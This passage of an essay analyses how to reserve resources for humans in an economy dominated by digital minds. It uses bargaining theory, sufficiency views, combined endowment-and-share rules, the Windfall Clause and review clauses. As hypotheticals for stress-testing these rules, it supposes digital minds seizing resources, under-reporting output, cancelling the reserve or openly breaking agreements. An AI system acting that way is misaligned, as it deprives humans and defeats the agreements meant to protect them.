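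Let R be total resources, x the amount humans get, and d the amount at which human well-being is zero. Digital minds get the rest, R − x. As in the earlier check of the 90% figure, d is today's world output, so we count only gains over the present.

### Adding up well-being

Suppose a society wants to maximize a weighted sum of human and digital well-being. Assume that human well-being is ln(x/d) and that digital well-being is proportional to resources, as it would be if digital minds could be copied freely. Let w be the amount of digital resources the society would give up to raise human well-being by one unit, which takes a 2.7-fold increase in human consumption.

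1. The sum is w ln(x/d) + (R − x).
2. Moving one more unit of resources to humans adds w/x to the sum and subtracts 1.
3. The gain and the loss balance when x = w.

The best reserve doesn't depend on the total, R, so it is a fixed endowment. If w equals today's world output, humans should get that much whether the economy grows a thousand or a trillion times larger, because any further unit would do more good if it went to digital minds.

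The answer changes if digital well-being also rises with the logarithm of resources. This could happen if a quota limited the number of digital minds and each gained less and less from running faster. Let v be the weight on humans and 1 − v the weight on digital minds.

1. The sum is v ln(x/d) + (1 − v) ln(R − x).
2. The gain and the loss balance when v/x = (1 − v)/(R − x).
3. Rearranging gives x = vR.

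This is a fixed fraction, and 0.01% is the best one if humans have 0.01% of the weight. With unlimited copying, the linear assumption is more plausible, which favours an endowment. But the choice of units can make a fixed fraction best again. If the society measures digital well-being as a proportion of the maximum, (R − x)/R, the best x is again a constant multiple of R, even though nobody's tastes have changed. The best rule therefore also depends on the earlier question of whether the reserve takes one ten-thousandth of the future or 10⁵⁴ lives.

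Shulman and Bostrom cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that a weighted sum is the right thing to maximize under certain assumptions but doesn't determine the weights. One proposal is to give all agents an equal say by putting their preferences on a common scale. If humanity and digital minds each count as one agent, with well-being running from 0 to 1, the best human share is roughly 1/ln(R/d), or 1.3% when R is 2 × 10³³ times today's output, the energy of 10²⁰ Suns. Shulman and Bostrom object that such methods could give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. The methods also ignore emotion, which people use to judge how strongly someone wants something, and powerful parties might refuse to cooperate on those terms.

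### What would the two sides agree to?

Bargaining theory avoids the problem of choosing weights. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who can both gain by cooperating, in more than one possible way. He assumes that they are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining, and fully informed about each other's preferences. Each one's utility is zero if they fail to agree. He then sets conditions for a reasonable agreement:

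- The two don't settle for one outcome if another would be better for both.
- If they would choose an outcome from a long list, they would also choose it from any shorter list that includes it.
- If their positions are exactly alike, they gain equally.

Nash proves that only one outcome meets all these conditions, the one with the largest product of the two gains. In his example, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. Each person's units are arbitrary, so this doesn't mean that Bill does better. Measuring Jack's utility in units a tenth the size would multiply every possible product by ten and leave the best trade the same, so nobody has to compare Bill's happiness with Jack's to find it.

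To apply this to a reserve, suppose that without a deal humans stay at d and digital minds get nothing. Suppose also that human well-being is logarithmic in resources and digital well-being is linear.

1. The product of the gains is ln(x/d) × (R − x).
2. It is largest when (R − x)/x = ln(x/d).

The human share falls as the economy grows, but very slowly. It is about 8% in an economy a million times today's size and still 1.4% in one with the energy of 10²⁰ Suns.

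If human well-being is bounded, at 1 − d/x, the same bargain gives humans much less:

1. The product is (1 − d/x)(R − x), which multiplies out to R + d − x − dR/x.
2. Its slope is zero when dR/x² = 1.
3. The human part is therefore x = √(dR).

Under this square-root rule, the amount reserved for humans doubles each time the economy quadruples. In an economy a million times today's size, humans get 1,000 times today's output, or $15.4 million a year each. They have 99.9% of their greatest possible well-being, and digital minds have 99.9% of all resources.

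The table shows the human share under each set of assumptions. In the first row, w is today's world output, and in the second, humans have 0.01% of the weight.

| Human well-being | Digital well-being | Method | Human part | Share at 1,000 times today's output | At 1,000,000 times | At 2 × 10³³ times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Linear | Weighted sum | Constant | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 5 × 10⁻³²% |
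| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | Weighted sum | Constant fraction | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Logarithmic | Linear | Nash bargain | Slowly falling fraction | 16% | 8.1% | 1.4% |
| Bounded | Linear | Nash bargain | √(dR) | 3.2% | 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵% |

Even the smallest share in the last row isn't poverty. It comes to about 2,200 stars, or one for every 3.7 million people.

### Why a fair bargain may not be just

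The 1.4% share is generous to humans because the calculation assumes that digital minds get nothing if the talks fail. That assumption is reasonable only while humans can refuse to create them. Suppose digital minds could take 99% of resources without a deal, leaving humans at d. Their gain from a deal is then 0.01R − x, and the human share drops from 1.4% to about 0.015% because what each side could do without the other's consent has changed, even though neither side's needs have.

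Shulman and Bostrom make a similar criticism of any theory that weights claims by bargaining power. Such a theory would stop super-beneficiaries from taking more than their power allowed, but it comes "perilously close" to the idea that might makes right. It also gives no guidance to parties who want to help the vulnerable regardless of their power. The objection applies to humans too, because if they used their present strength to claim a large share, they would have little ground to complain when digital minds later did the same.

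Nash's solution also gives less to people who are easier to satisfy. When both sides value money in direct proportion to its amount, they make equal profits, so humans who wanted resources as insatiably as digital minds do would get about half of everything. Humans with logarithmic wants get 1.4%, and those whose wants have a ceiling get 2,200 stars. Each side would therefore gain by exaggerating its appetite. Nash rules this out by assuming that both sides know each other's preferences, but a company that designs digital minds could get them a larger share by making them truly insatiable.

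Nash's conditions aren't the only reasonable ones either. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) show that a different set of conditions leads to a different unique solution, in which each side gets the same proportion of the most it could hope to gain. With logarithmic human wants, this raises the human share from 1.4% to about 4%. With bounded wants, it gives exactly the same square root as Nash's solution, so the square-root rule holds whichever of the two methods the parties prefer.

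### When enough is enough

On a sufficiency view, justice requires that everyone has enough, and people who already have enough have no claim to a larger share. On this view, the reserve should be the amount of resources needed to give every human enough, once the economy can supply that amount, and it should stay the same however large the economy becomes. The first of Bostrom and Shulman's three minimum levels, a fantastically good life for everybody, works like such a threshold.

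The cost depends on the threshold, but growth makes even a lavish one affordable. At $100 million a year per person, Shulman's illustrative figure, S is about 6,500 times today's output. That is 0.65% of an economy a million times larger than today's, and less than a billionth of one 10¹³ times larger.

Bargaining could produce the same result. If human well-being rises in proportion to resources until S and then stops rising, the product of the gains is largest at x = S whenever R is more than twice S. A sufficiency view therefore suits people who think human wants level off sharply, but it doesn't depend on that belief. Its supporters can accept that a tenth mansion would make someone happier and still deny that this gives the person a claim on anyone else.

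Critics can reply that any exact threshold is arbitrary, since a dollar just below it counts heavily and a dollar just above it counts for nothing. The view also has to apply to digital minds, and if each of them is entitled to enough, copying brings back the problem with equal payments. The threshold alone doesn't settle who should go without. And if humans need a certain proportion of all resources to defend themselves, the amount they need for safety rises as the economy grows, so no fixed S will stay sufficient.

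### Four ways to combine a quantity and a percentage

Negotiators who can't agree on how human wants behave could promise some of each. The four designs here use the running example's endowment, equal to today's world output, and its 0.01% fraction:

- **Floor plus share:** humans get the endowment and 0.01% of output on top.
- **Greater of the two:** each year, humans get whichever is larger.
- **Tapering share:** humans get √(dR), so their percentage falls as their income rises.
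- **Earth plus a share of space:** humans own the Earth and get 0.01% of everything the economy produces elsewhere.

The table gives the human part in multiples of today's world output, so 1 means $15,400 a year per person.

| Rule | Output at today's level | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 10¹³ times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed endowment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fixed fraction | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 100 | 1 billion |
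| Floor plus share | 1.0001 | 1.1 | 101 | 1 billion |
| Greater of the two | 1 | 1 | 100 | 1 billion |
| Tapering share | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | 3.2 million |
| Earth plus a share of space | 1 | 1.1 | 101 | 1 billion |

The last row assumes that the Earth keeps producing as much as it does now and that all growth happens in space. If humans used all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, the planet alone might produce up to 10,000 times as much.

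A floor plus a share fixes the main weakness of each simple promise, because the floor keeps humans from starving while they wait for growth and the share lets their income rise with the economy. But at today's output, the rule would require slightly more than the world produces. One solution is to limit the floor to 10% of output, so it starts at $1,540 per person and reaches $15,400 once the economy has grown tenfold. People could manage on the lower amount if they still had wages or savings, but they would be in serious trouble if machines took their jobs before the economy had grown that much.

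The combined rule also leaves more to argue about, because the parties must agree on a price index or a list of goods for the floor and on what the share is a percentage of. But digital minds could break one part of the rule and leave the other in place. In an economy a million times today's size, cancelling the share would save them 100 times today's output, and cancelling the floor as well would save only an amount equal to today's output. Humans would be wise to put the floor in a separate agreement, so that a dispute over the share wouldn't affect it.

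Reserving the greater of the fixed percentage and the fixed quantity takes slightly less from digital minds than reserving the sum of the two, and it protects humans about as well in a crash. If output fell from a million times today's level to 1,000 times, the reserve would fall from 100 times today's output to just today's output, which would still be only 0.1% of the economy. The British monarchy's funding rule, which keeps each payment from falling below last year's, would have held the reserve at a tenth of the shrunken economy. The floor should therefore be a fixed minimum and not last year's payment. The weakness is that humans gain nothing from growth until the economy is 10,000 times today's size. If digital minds reported only half their output, they could delay that point until the economy had doubled again.

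In the early years, a tapering share pays far more than a fixed 0.01% of output. It pays about $490,000 per person when output is 1,000 times today's, and it stays ahead until output is 100 million times today's. For people with logarithmic wants, it is always worth exactly half as much as owning everything, and for people with bounded wants, it is soon worth nearly as much as owning everything. Whether digital minds would be less tempted to cancel it than the fixed fraction depends on what cancelling would cost. If the cost is 0.1% of output, the tapering share is safe once the economy has grown a millionfold. If the cost is fixed at 10 times today's output, digital minds would be tempted to cancel the tapering share once the economy was more than 100 times today's size, long before they would be tempted to cancel the fixed fraction. Under the tapering share, humans' relative influence would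 also shrink toward nothing.

The human share has to fall gradually as output grows. If it dropped from 1% to 0.1% when output passed some threshold, humans would lose nine tenths of their income at once. Digital minds would rush to cross the threshold, and humans would try to stop them.

Owning the Earth protects people from rising prices for land and food, which a payment in money can't do reliably. *Sanctuary for Humans* argues that people who feared replacement would resist any strange future, even a good one, because it is "hard to reason with a gun pointed at your head". With a permanent home, they could think more clearly about what to do with the rest of the universe. People who care only about total well-being might also not mind giving up the Earth. Bostrom and Shulman note that such people are not impatient and don't mind where well-being occurs, so their influence might mostly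 affect distant galaxies in the far future.

Trammell and Ho give three general reasons for handing out assets instead of cash, and all apply here. People might save too little or invest badly, concentrated ownership can harm everyone else, and some things, surely including a planet's climate, are cheaper to manage together. They also suggest a government might limit borrowing against future payments. Without such a limit on the space share, one generation could spend what later generations were due to receive.

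This design fails if it begins before industry can move into space. Until then, humans could lease land and power to digital minds, though tenants that powerful might not leave when the lease ended. The space share also needs a government. In the comments on *Sanctuary for Humans*, one reader warns that if each person controls a separate share, 0.1% of people could use theirs for something that 95% find abhorrent, such as torturing copies of a political figure. Another replies that people with no use for their computing power could rent it out, and that general laws could forbid abhorrent uses, but neither reader explains who would enforce those laws in another galaxy.

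Once industry can leave the planet, reserving the Earth plus a share of space is probably the best of the four rules for people with no other income, because the most important part of it is the Earth, which they already occupy. Until then, a floor with a limit and a small share is more realistic.

### Rising rates: the Windfall Clause

A detailed proposal for a rate that changes with size already exists, though it concerns companies and not digital minds. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, suggest that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any historically extreme profits. In their illustration, the rate depends on a company's yearly profits as a share of world output:

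| Profits, as a share of world output | Rate on the profits in this bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company with profits equal to 2% of world output would pay nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, and 20% on the rest. In total, it would owe 0.209% of world output, about a tenth of its profits. In another example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and owes $488 billion, or about $60 for each person now alive.

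O'Keefe and colleagues tie the brackets to world output because a profit that looks enormous today might be modest in a much larger economy. Each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket, so a company always keeps part of every extra dollar it earns. A tapering human share would also need to apply each rate only within its bracket, but with rates that fall instead of rise.

Their proposal also gives two reasons to make the promise early. Small payments begin before the large ones, which gives the recipients time to build institutions and gives courts evidence that the company meant to be bound. The promise is cheap while success is unlikely. If a company has a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 and discounts the future at 10% a year, the promise costs it about $649 million today. As the company's prospects improve, the cost rises and its willingness to sign probably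 falls. Digital minds, or the companies that build them, would similarly find a human reserve easiest to accept while nobody knew who would end up rich.

The brackets work poorly if many small owners hold the wealth. Suppose AI companies together earn profits equal to half of world output:

- One company would owe 21.8% of world output.
- Ten equal companies would owe 8.1% between them.
- Fifty would owe 0.45%.
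- Five hundred would owe nothing.

The clause could count a company's subsidiaries as part of the company, but independent copies of a digital mind needn't be anyone's subsidiaries. An economy of many small digital businesses could grow without limit while none of them ever owed humans anything. A reserve for humans should therefore depend on the size of the whole economy rather than the size of each payer.

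Enforcement is another weakness, because any company that owed a large sum would be among the world's most powerful organisations. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that such a company might find loopholes, or bribe or threaten judges. They suggest giving the recipients part-ownership of the company, making it pay their legal fees, and giving them access to any AI that would help it in court. Humans in a dispute with digital minds would badly need such an AI, but they would also need to know whether it was loyal to them.

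A later version of the idea uses a share to pay for a minimum income. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, has researched a fund in which everyone born on Earth would be entitled to a share. The Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* describes such a fund as paying the poorest people first, to create a steadily rising minimum income. If $488 billion went only to the poorest tenth of today's population, each person would receive about $595, compared with $60 if it were split equally among everyone. But the minimum could fall in a bad year unless the fund held savings. Noema's *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* criticizes both the Windfall Clause and basic income for relying entirely on redistribution. Any human reserve that depends on yearly payments from digital minds has the same weakness.

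### Who may reopen the deal?

All of these rules contain definitions that will go out of date. In the legal report *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, O'Keefe, the Windfall Clause proposal's lead author, argues that people who make agreements before advanced AI arrives may need to accept some binding decisions made afterwards, within limits they set in advance. They don't know which future will happen, can't list all the possible ones, and may find the real one unfamiliar. O'Keefe illustrates a more ordinary surprise with a long-term lease on a neon sign. The sign became useless when wartime rules restricted lighting at night.

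One legal tool in the report is an option, an offer that one side can't withdraw, so the other can accept it later. Humans could start with a fixed endowment and an option to exchange it for a fraction once they had seen how fast the economy was growing. But if the exchange were final, they would lose the minimum that the endowment guaranteed. Giving them whichever is greater, the endowment or the fraction, is safer because it effectively lets them choose again every year.

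Bostrom and Shulman also advise against making too many specific permanent choices early, particularly ones that could remove the will to reverse them. They think treaty bots could carry out agreements that require judgement, which might include a promise of a good life and not just a stated sum. They are less sure that AI would help much with reaching agreements.

A review gives the stronger side a lawful way to shrink the reserve, so it matters a great deal who can start one. O'Keefe and colleagues tentatively recommend that a company be able to ask for a suitable tax to replace its Windfall Clause payments, and suggest that an independent global body could decide such requests. The equivalent rule for a human reserve would let digital minds reopen the deal whenever it became a burden to them. Letting only humans ask for a review would leave digital minds no lawful way to correct a real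 mistake, and they might simply stop honoring the reserve. But if either side could ask, the stronger one could wait for the moment that suited it best.

Growth could trigger the reviews, for example each time output rose tenfold. There would be 13 reviews by the time the economy reached 10¹³ times today's size, or about one every three years if it doubled annually. A fixed interval is harder to choose. For minds that think 1,000 times faster than humans, ten calendar years would feel like 10,000, while a review every ten subjective years would require humans to renegotiate every three or four days. A growth trigger avoids that problem, but someone independent has to measure the growth.

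Humans also need a place in the negotiations. *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts* (Miller and Watson, 2025) models a group of insiders who negotiate repeatedly and make promises to outsiders. Because the outsiders don't take part, the insiders' promises to them can't extend beyond the next round of negotiation. If the insiders renegotiate in every period, they can reward outsiders only with direct payments. If digital minds left humans out of their negotiations, humans would therefore do better to insist on property or immediate payment than to rely on a promise about the distant future.

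The terms that apply during negotiations can matter as much as who attends. As *Relational Contracting, Negotiation* points out, the previous contract determines what each side gets if they fail to agree on a new one. Suppose the two sides are dividing 100 units a year, twice as many units are worth twice as much to each side, and a dispute wastes 20. If the old terms would leave each side with 40 during the dispute, Nash's bargaining solution gives them 50 each. If payments to humans would instead stop during the dispute while digital minds kept 80, it gives humans 10 and digital minds 90.

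A cautious review clause would keep the old terms in force until humans and digital minds had both approved new ones. It would let them update the base, the price index and the list of goods, but not lower the minimum reserved for humans. Digital minds could still refuse to hand over the resources, but they would have to break the agreement openly instead of amending it.
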